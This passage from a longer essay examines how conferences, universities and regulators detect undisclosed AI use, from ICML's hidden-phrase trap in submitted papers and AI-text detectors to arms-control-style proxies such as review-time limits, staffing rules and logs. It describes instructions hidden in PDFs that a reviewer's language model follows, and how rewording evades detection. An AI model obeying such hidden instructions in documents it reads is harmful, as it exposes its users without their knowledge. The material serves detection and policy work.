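An innocent reviewer could be flagged only by happening to use both phrases hidden in the paper. Suppose a typical review contained eight of the 170,000 possible phrases by chance. It would include both hidden phrases about once in 500 million reviews, so the chance of a false match among 53,000 reviews would be about 1 in 10,000. The organisers calculated the same error rate. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, explain that a detector that looks for typical features of AI prose will repeatedly accuse someone who naturally writes that way, whereas no writing style makes two randomly chosen phrases likely.

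The 1% is a minimum, because the method misses far more than it catches. Agarwal and colleagues warn that it may find only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". It caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the form with few changes. Reviewers could escape detection by rewording the answer or removing an odd phrase, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Some models also ignored the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests.

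Hidden phrases also can't show whether a model judged the paper or only read it. The same search flagged 2.9% of reviews under the looser rule, but the organisers took no action because that rule allowed reviewers to give papers to a model.

### How many reviewers broke the ban?

In July 2026 Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously. Of 732 who said they had worked under the strict rule, 22.5% admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the strict rule. If the answers are representative, about 2,900 of them used AI, and the hidden phrases exposed about one in six of those who did.

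That estimate is rough, since only about 7% of ICML's reviewers took part in the survey. Some of the breaches may also have been minor. Nearly three quarters of reviewers who used AI, under either rule, said they had used it to edit or polish their own text.

Pangram, an AI-text detector, gave a higher figure. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned one of the two rules to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to accept either, and later ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram. It classified 52% of the reviews under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 65% under the looser rule. The ban seems to have reduced AI use by about a fifth in this group. ICML announced its penalties only after collecting the offending reviews, so the reduction probably came more from the rule itself, or from fear of getting caught, than from seeing others lose their papers.

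The gap between 52% and 22.5% has several possible explanations. People may have kept quiet even in an anonymous survey, and the two figures describe different groups. The ban also exempted spelling and grammar checkers, which some reviewers may not have considered AI.

The breaches did little visible harm. Papers received almost the same average score under both rules (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6), and ICML accepted about 27% of them under each. However, the choice of rule changed AI use in only about 13 of every 100 reviews by the randomly assigned reviewers, so any effect of AI on those reviews would be hard to see in the average. Given the statistical uncertainty, AI could have raised or lowered the scores in those reviews by about half a point.

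Reviewers found the looser rule even harder to keep. Of 425 who worked under it, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. About 24% had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% had let it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had used it to identify strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers who acknowledged doubtful uses often mentioned their workload or said they were unsure what the rule allowed. This rule targeted delegation itself, and ICML had no reliable way to tell who broke it.

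### How many reviews does AI write elsewhere?

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, so outsiders can test them for AI-generated text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector Pangram rated 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. The company that sells Pangram also tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found that it rated none of them as fully AI-generated.

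That check does not cover reviews that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on about 50,000 reviews of known origin. Pangram identified at least 97% of the reviews that a model had written from the paper and some general instructions, and it never flagged an unaided human review. But it also classified as AI-generated 3.1% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and 93% of those that newer models had expanded from a human reviewer's main points into a full review. A person may have made the judgment in such cases, so the estimate of 21% probably includes some reviewers who decided for themselves.

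In a sample of reviews from about 600 ICLR papers, Pangram's tool classified 24% as AI-generated, while a rival detector, *Sem-Detect* (2026), classified only 5% that way. Both found signs of AI in most reviews (56% and 66%, respectively). Their results differ mainly on whether AI wrote a review or refined a human's work, and nobody knows the true answer for these reviews.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence that Pangram's ratings are accurate. A search of ICLR authors' comments found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated, and Pangram had rated 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. But Pangram had published its ratings online, so some authors may have looked them up before complaining. Authors challenged only about one in 300 of the reviews Pangram had flagged, which suggests that a conference relying on complaints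 would hear about very few of them.

Estimates from earlier conferences are somewhat lower. Saha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues that estimated how much of the review text at four conferences a model had substantially changed. The table compares the main estimates.

| Reviews | Method | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, under the ban | Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews | Misses most careful use |
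| ICML 2026, under the ban | Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers used AI | Few responses, and some people may not admit it |
| ICML 2026, under the ban, randomly assigned reviewers | Pangram | 52% of reviews AI-generated or mixed | Does not show who made the judgment |
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | 21% of reviews fully AI-generated | Flags 3% of polished human reviews and most expanded notes |
| ICLR 2026, sample | Sem-Detect | 5% of reviews fully AI-generated | Unknown error rate on these reviews |
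| Four conferences, 2023–24 | Statistical estimate for the text as a whole | 6.5–16.9% of review text | Cannot identify individual reviews |

### Disclosure instead of a ban

ICLR's 2026 policy, announced in advance, allowed reviewers to use language models but required them to disclose any use and held them responsible for what they submitted. When complaints about AI-generated reviews spread in November 2025, ICLR said it would use detectors only to flag suspicious reviews. Senior reviewers would then check those reviews for faults such as false claims and invented references, and reviewers found at fault could have their own papers rejected.

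An invented reference is wrong whoever wrote it, so the conference can punish it without proving that AI was involved. But this does not catch an undisclosed AI review with no obvious mistakes. Disclosure depends on honesty, and *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' AI policies have not led to reliable disclosure.

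ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review to submit the assessment they wrote themselves, along with their exchanges with the model. If a reviewer is honest, this separates their own judgment from the model's polishing. But the requirement makes admitting AI use more work than denying it, and a dishonest reviewer could have a model write the "original" assessment too.

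### Essays and exams

Students also have strong reasons to let AI do their work. In a 2025 survey of 1,041 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, 88% said they had used generative AI for assessed work. Many courses allow some uses of AI, so the 88% figure doesn't measure cheating, but 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

Markers rarely notice answers written by AI. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised online exams under the names of 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading. The markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of these answers. On average, the GPT-4 answers earned marks about half a grade boundary higher than those of real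 students.

Early detectors were often unfair to non-native English writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran 91 essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-written. The best detectors have since improved a great deal, as Saha and colleagues' results show, but even a small error rate can produce many false accusations when most students are honest.

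Suppose a course lets students polish their own writing with AI. Of its 1,000 students, 900 do so and 100 submit essays that a model wrote. If a detector performs as Pangram did on peer reviews, it flags 97 of the 100 dishonest students and about 27 (3%) of the 900 honest ones. About 22% of the students it flags are therefore innocent.

| Share of students who submit an AI-written essay | Dishonest students flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent | The same share if honest students write unaided |
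|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 15 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 97 | 27 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 19 | 29 | 60% | 0.5% |

The last column uses the false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram's maker reports for entirely human writing. Both cases use the same detector, so most of the false accusations come from allowing students to polish their essays. Error rates may differ between student essays and peer reviews.

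Dishonest students can make the detector less useful by disguising their essays. When Saha and colleagues ran AI-written reviews through a commercial paraphrasing tool, Pangram rated only 45% as AI-generated. If all 100 dishonest students in the example did this, the detector would flag 45 of them along with 27 honest students, so 38% of the flagged students would be innocent. A teacher might reasonably ask a flagged student to explain the essay, but a flag alone is poor grounds for failing a student.

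Some universities have given up on AI detectors. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged. Curtin University in Australia disabled the same tool in January 2026. The University of Sydney now allows AI by default in unsupervised work and restricts it in supervised assessments, where staff can see what students are doing.

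### Is "unenforceable" the right word?

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing. Their conclusion is convincing if enforcement means punishing reviewers because a detector flagged them. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If people had written all of these reviews and used AI only to polish them, a false alarm rate of 3% would have produced about 2,250 wrongful accusations.

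A complete ban is easier to enforce because any sign of AI then counts as a breach. The detector Pangram still rated 93% of AI-written reviews as AI-generated or mixed after the paraphrasing tool had disguised them. It would miss about 75% of the reviews that AI had merely polished, but that matters less if the aim is to stop AI from making the judgment. Organisers who want human judgment may therefore have to ban harmless help as well.

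ICML punished breaches of its ban harshly but had a fairly low chance of detecting them. If about 2,900 reviewers broke the ban, the 497 rejections averaged 0.17 submissions per violator. ICML accepts just over a quarter of submissions, so each violator's expected loss was about one twentieth of an accepted paper, and authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. A reviewer with several papers to read might well take that risk. The risk is even smaller for someone who knows about the hidden phrases, and some reviewers Kim and colleagues surveyed already considered this detection method obsolete.

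Yet most reviewers said they followed the ban. Of those who explained why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned following the policy. Like many participants in the die-roll experiments, they seem to have followed a rule they could probably have broken safely.

The best argument for a rule that organisers can rarely enforce is that it guides people who want to do what others expect of them. It reduced AI use even among reviewers who had no strong preference for the rule. For 29% of ICML's main-track papers, authors had asked for reviewers who would not use AI, and a ban that some reviewers break gives these authors more of what they wanted than no ban. A ban also lets organisers punish a flagrant breach without showing that the review was bad.

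Support for a rule may not depend on everyone following it. Kim and colleagues asked people whether their preferred policy would change if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered in their own words, 44% said it would stay the same and only 4% said it would change. The rest gave no clear answer.

Critics object that such rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". In Agarwal and colleagues' earlier surveys, about 40% of respondents said that being unable to use AI to help with writing would hamper them. Under a ban, reviewers who comply spend longer on their reviews than those who cheat, who usually get away with it. If Popitz was right, publicizing that more than a fifth of reviewers admit cheating could make the others less willing to comply.

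Milder penalties would make weak evidence more useful. ICML rejected a reciprocal reviewer's paper over a single flagged review, which is defensible when the chance of any false alarm is 1 in 10,000. If a fifth of flagged people may be innocent, an organiser could start with a conversation and reject papers only for repeated breaches, much as the irrigators used graduated sanctions. Kim and colleagues also recommend clearer examples of what is allowed and better incentives for reviewers.

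The case for a rarely enforced rule is weaker for the invented benefits office. The office would save nearly 300 hours a week by breaking the ban, compared with a few hours for a reviewer. Even if a ban reduced delegation by a fifth there too, software would still settle four-fifths of the claims it would have settled without the ban.

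## If delegation cannot be seen, what could be regulated in its place?

A regulator who can't tell whether a caseworker exercised judgment could instead regulate an observable proxy, meaning something that usually goes with judgment. For example, European police can't measure a lorry driver's fatigue at the roadside, so the law limits driving hours and requires lorries to carry a device that records them.

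A good proxy is easy to check, hard to fake and closely tied to the hidden act. Few proxies meet all three conditions. A signature is easy to check but very easy to fake. An inspector could decide a week's claims again, which would be hard to cheat but would take as long as the caseworkers should have spent on them.

### Counting launchers instead of warheads

The best-known proxy comes from nuclear arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Both sides feared warheads, but they could see only the missile silos from satellites, not how many warheads each missile inside carried. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) explains that SALT I limited launchers such as silos partly because each side could monitor them. The agreement held the Americans to 1,054 silos and the Soviets to 1,618 but did not limit warheads,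 according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

Silos are easy to count and hard to hide, but their number is only a rough guide to the number of warheads, because one missile can carry several. The table uses estimates from Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*.

| Missiles | Launchers, 1972 | Launchers, 1980 | Warheads, 1972 | Warheads, 1980 |
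|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, on land | 1,547 | 1,398 | 1,547 | 5,002 |
| American, on land | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,644 | 2,144 |
| Soviet, on submarines | 503 | 990 | 458 | 1,910 |
| American, on submarines | 656 | 592 | 2,384 | 4,896 |

The number of Soviet land-based launchers fell by a tenth while the number of warheads on them more than tripled. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, concludes that the talks made the arms race worse because they left multiple warheads unrestricted. But the launcher limit can't explain the whole increase, since the Americans had begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before the limit took effect.

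Negotiators later tried to repair the proxy with a counting rule. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying several. This removed the advantage of secretly adding warheads, but it also penalised restraint. Lowenthal calculated that if each missile counted at its tested maximum, 550 American missiles carrying 1,650 warheads would count as carrying 3,850, which would give the United States a reason to load them fully. Similarly, if a regulator presumed that every office with capable software was delegating, an office that used the software only for summaries would be treated as a delegator anyway, and would have a reason to start delegating to save staff time.

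A later treaty, New START, let inspectors choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds one warhead. The host country could cover the vehicles to hide their design, but inspectors could still count them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.

### When an inspection reveals too much

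Governments could have avoided proxies by letting inspectors open the silos. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why they usually refuse. An inspection must be thorough enough to catch cheating, but what inspectors learn may also help an enemy attack. If no inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, both sides keep arming, even though a deal would leave them better off.

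Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They reached no agreement on aircraft, since a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would expose how few weapons it had.

Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of his palaces after it had ended its banned weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An insurer that refuses to open its claims system may likewise be protecting its fraud checks from competitors.

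Under the 1987 ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union, a sensor at a missile factory showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party who reports only whether a state is complying. That works only if both sides trust the third party, but American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

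Earlier scholars had put more weight on domestic politics, and three sets of cases can't settle how much each explanation matters. But the dilemma fits insurers that want to police an agreement among themselves, because thorough inspections would show rivals how each company assesses claims. It is milder for a benefits office, which has no competitors, and a regulator can compel access. Cost is a bigger obstacle there, because rechecking every claim would cost as much as deciding it properly in the first place, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspectors as negligible compared with that of an arms race.

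### Time, caseload and staff

A **minimum review time** would expose batch sign-offs like Cigna's. The 300,000 refusals that ProPublica reported took 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 145 doctors, at 40 hours a week without leave. However, a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else, so the recorded time is only an upper limit on how long they spent reading.

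A **limit on cases per reviewer** is harder to evade, because it doesn't depend on a clock inside the office's own software. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Working full-time on nothing else, that doctor would have had about ten seconds for each. An inspector could have worked this out from the number of refusals the doctor signed and the number of working days. An organisation could get around the limit by spreading the signatures over more people, but it would have to find them and persuade them to sign.

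American law already uses both measures for a task in which nobody can see whether a person is paying attention. Technicians who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, or about five minutes a slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that it judged normal. The EU AI Act has no comparable limit. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but does not specify how many people or how long they should spend.

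**Staffing** is the proxy most like a missile silo, because it is hard to hide. Caseworkers take months to hire and train, they cost money every week, and their wages leave records with the employer, banks and tax authorities. If Cigna had assigned 20 full-time doctors to those refusals, they could have spent at most 83 seconds on each, even if their signatures suggested a longer review. California uses staffing as a proxy for care in its hospitals, where most general wards must have at least one nurse for every five patients.

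A regulator can use a payroll to show that an organisation had too few people available, but not that enough of them did the work. Lowenthal describes a similar limit at missile factories, where outsiders could notice a change of shifts but could not identify the product unless they saw it leave. An insurer might employ 145 doctors who mostly handle appeals, so the regulator would need to know how many hours each doctor spent on the claims in question, and would have to rely on the insurer for that figure.

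### Overrides, planted errors and logs

**Override rates** can identify an office whose caseworkers never disagree with the software. But a high rate of agreement proves little on its own, and staff can fake disagreement. The EU's highest court relied on a related pattern in the SCHUFA case, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a minimum override rate. A regulator would do better to use the rate privately to choose which offices to visit than to announce a quota, which would cause some claimants to lose their benefits.

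**Planted errors** show whether a reviewer rarely objects because the machine is accurate or because the reviewer isn't checking, so they are more closely tied to judgment than any of the other measures. American rules come close to using them by requiring everyone who examines cervical smears to pass an annual test on ten slides, but the examiners know that it is a test. Hidden test cases would show more about an ordinary working day, although a caseworker could still use a second AI system to pass them.

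Retained logs could show when a draft appeared, which documents the caseworker opened and when the approval followed. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Only systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must log more detail, including when each use began and ended and who verified the result. A benefits system could therefore comply with a log that doesn't show how long anyone spent on a claim.

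The logging duty, like the AI Act's oversight duty, does not start until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits. Under amendments the European Union adopted in 2026, systems already in use before the start date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its software in 2027 may have nearly three years before the logging rules apply to it.

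Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require both suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The exposed cases in welfare and insurance took four to five years on average to come to light, so an organisation that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted nearly all the evidence by then. Someone inside the organisation could also write false entries, since software can generate a plausible history of clicks.

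Arms control offers a partial remedy. The SALT II treaty banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, including encrypting the signals from missile tests. Americans often accused the Soviets of encrypting them anyway, and a joint commission could only negotiate over the accusations. A domestic regulator could go further and treat missing logs as a breach in themselves. The EU's AI Office can now order companies to retain data, and it can enter their premises and question staff. But these powers mainly cover systems whose maker also built the underlying AI model, and they don't extend to an unrelated office that uses one.

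### Invoices, hearings and witnesses

Procurement records can expose software that an office left off a register. Usage bills also give a rough idea of how many files the software processed, since suppliers often charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. It is hard to tell from a bill whether the model summarised a claim or decided it, because it has to read the whole file either way. An office could also keep the bill low by running a free model on its own computers. EU law makes public bodies publish notices of large contracts, but for reasons unrelated to delegation.

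**In-person hearings** let the claimant meet the person who is supposed to decide. Someone who has not read the file will struggle to answer questions about it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required agencies to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, and the deciding official to give reasons based on the evidence heard there. The GDPR gives people a right to express their view about some automated decisions, but no right to a meeting. Universities get a similar benefit from supervised and oral exams.

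Hearings take a lot of staff time. If each took half an hour, the invented benefits office would need 200 more hours a week, or five more caseworkers, to handle its 400 claims. Holding hearings only for refusals would cut this to 80 hours if the office refused 40% of claims. An official could also listen and then enter whatever the software proposed, although having to explain the decision face to face would make that uncomfortable.

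**Protection and rewards for whistleblowers** rely on people who already know what happens. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to anyone who reports a breach of it. The American False Claims Act goes further and gives people who expose fraud against the federal government 15–30% of the money recovered, much as the accuser in Castellón received a share of the fine. The American law would not reward someone who revealed that a private insurer had deceived its customers.

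Suppose each of the office's eight caseworkers has an independent 2% chance a year of reporting the 20-second approvals. The chance that at least one reports them is then about 15%. A reward that raised each caseworker's chance to 5% would raise the overall chance to about 34%, but if only two caseworkers were left, the overall chance would be about 10% even with the reward. A staffing rule would therefore preserve potential witnesses as well as reviewers. Rewards may also attract false or exaggerated reports, so an investigator would still have to check them against records.

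### Can a proxy survive being measured?

The main objection to all these measures is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The Soviet Union began to fit several warheads to each of its land-based missiles only after SALT I limited silos, though the Americans had already begun to do so. Review times may be a good sign of judgment today because nobody has a reason to fake them. The United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* (2026), by Tshilidzi Marwala, makes the same point about the targets that organisations give to AI systems: "The metric is not the mission."

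A proxy can still work after people start to game it if faking it costs nearly as much as complying. An office that must employ eight caseworkers saves no wages by letting software decide. The table applies this to the earlier repeated game. In that game, an office gained 3 points a month by delegating, which was worthwhile unless others had at least an 8% chance of noticing. The table assumes that the whole gain comes from saved staff time, and that the office has to pay for the required hours even if nobody reads a file.

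| Average time per claim that the office must pay for | Paid hours a week | Hours saved by delegating | Detection rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement (20 seconds) | 2 | 298 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 67 | 233 | 6.5% |
| 30 minutes | 200 | 100 | 2.8% |
| 45 minutes | 300 | 0 | None |

The regulator doesn't have to catch every rubber-stamped decision for this to help. The CIA's *SALT II* similarly argues that verification should be judged by whether it protects the substance of an agreement, not by whether it detects the slightest violation. Caseworkers with 45 paid minutes and nothing else to do might read the file. But managers would be tempted to give them other work in those minutes, such as answering the phone, and delegation would then save staff time again.

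The method works less well when the organisation gains from the decision's outcome as well as from the saved labour. Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it refused. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a faked ten-minute review costs $25, and the insurer is still $110 better off. The review would have to last 54 minutes to remove the gain. A heavy penalty for each wrongful refusal would probably deter such an insurer better than a minimum review time.

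### The burden on honest offices

Any proxy also constrains organisations that were already following the norm. Suppose half of the benefits office's claims are simple and take 10 minutes, while the rest take 80, which gives the same average of 45. A minimum of 30 minutes for every claim would waste 20 minutes on each of the 200 simple ones, or 67 hours a week. A rule about the average would avoid this waste, and an inspector can check an average from the payroll, but the office could then neglect difficult claims as long as its total time met the required average.

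Small organisations will ask for exemptions, as they usually do. The EU's 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized firms meet some of the AI Act's quality-management duties in a simplified way. The EU defines such firms partly by how many people they employ, so a company that has replaced its claims staff with software can look small. An exemption based on the number of decisions would avoid rewarding companies for replacing staff.

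Detailed logs reduce the privacy of caseworkers and claimants. A log detailed enough to prove that someone read a file slowly also lets a manager punish them for it, and Cigna's scorecards were timing records of this kind. Borrowing the idea behind the factory sensor and the covered warheads, a regulator could require the software to report only how many claims were reviewed in less than a set time, without names or medical details, and open individual records only when that number looked suspicious.

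AI suppliers could serve as Coe and Vaynman's third party. A supplier that hosts the software could keep a sealed copy of the timing records that the customer could not alter, and release it only to the regulator. A law that applied to every supplier would remove their fear of losing customers to a more discreet competitor, but it would not cover offices that run a model on their own machines.

### Does AI make auditing cheaper?

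Marwala argues that AI is making verification "cheaper, faster and more continuous", since it can compare what an organisation claims with records from many other places. This seems plausible for some of the measures above. Software could check every office's weekly decisions against its payroll, leave calendar and invoices, and flag those where the hours don't add up. It could also decide the benefits office's 400 claims again overnight and pick out the 20 where it disagrees most with the office. A person could then read those in 15 hours, instead of the 300 needed for all 400.

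But those 20 files would mostly reveal mistakes, which a person could have made. If the auditor's model agreed with the office on nearly everything, the caseworkers might have judged well, or the office might be using a similar model. Language models also make written evidence easier to fake, because they can write case notes and varied reasons for every claim in the queue and include a believable number of overrides. AI therefore helps an auditor most with evidence from outside the office's computers, such as wages that a bank has paid or a claimant's account of a hearing.
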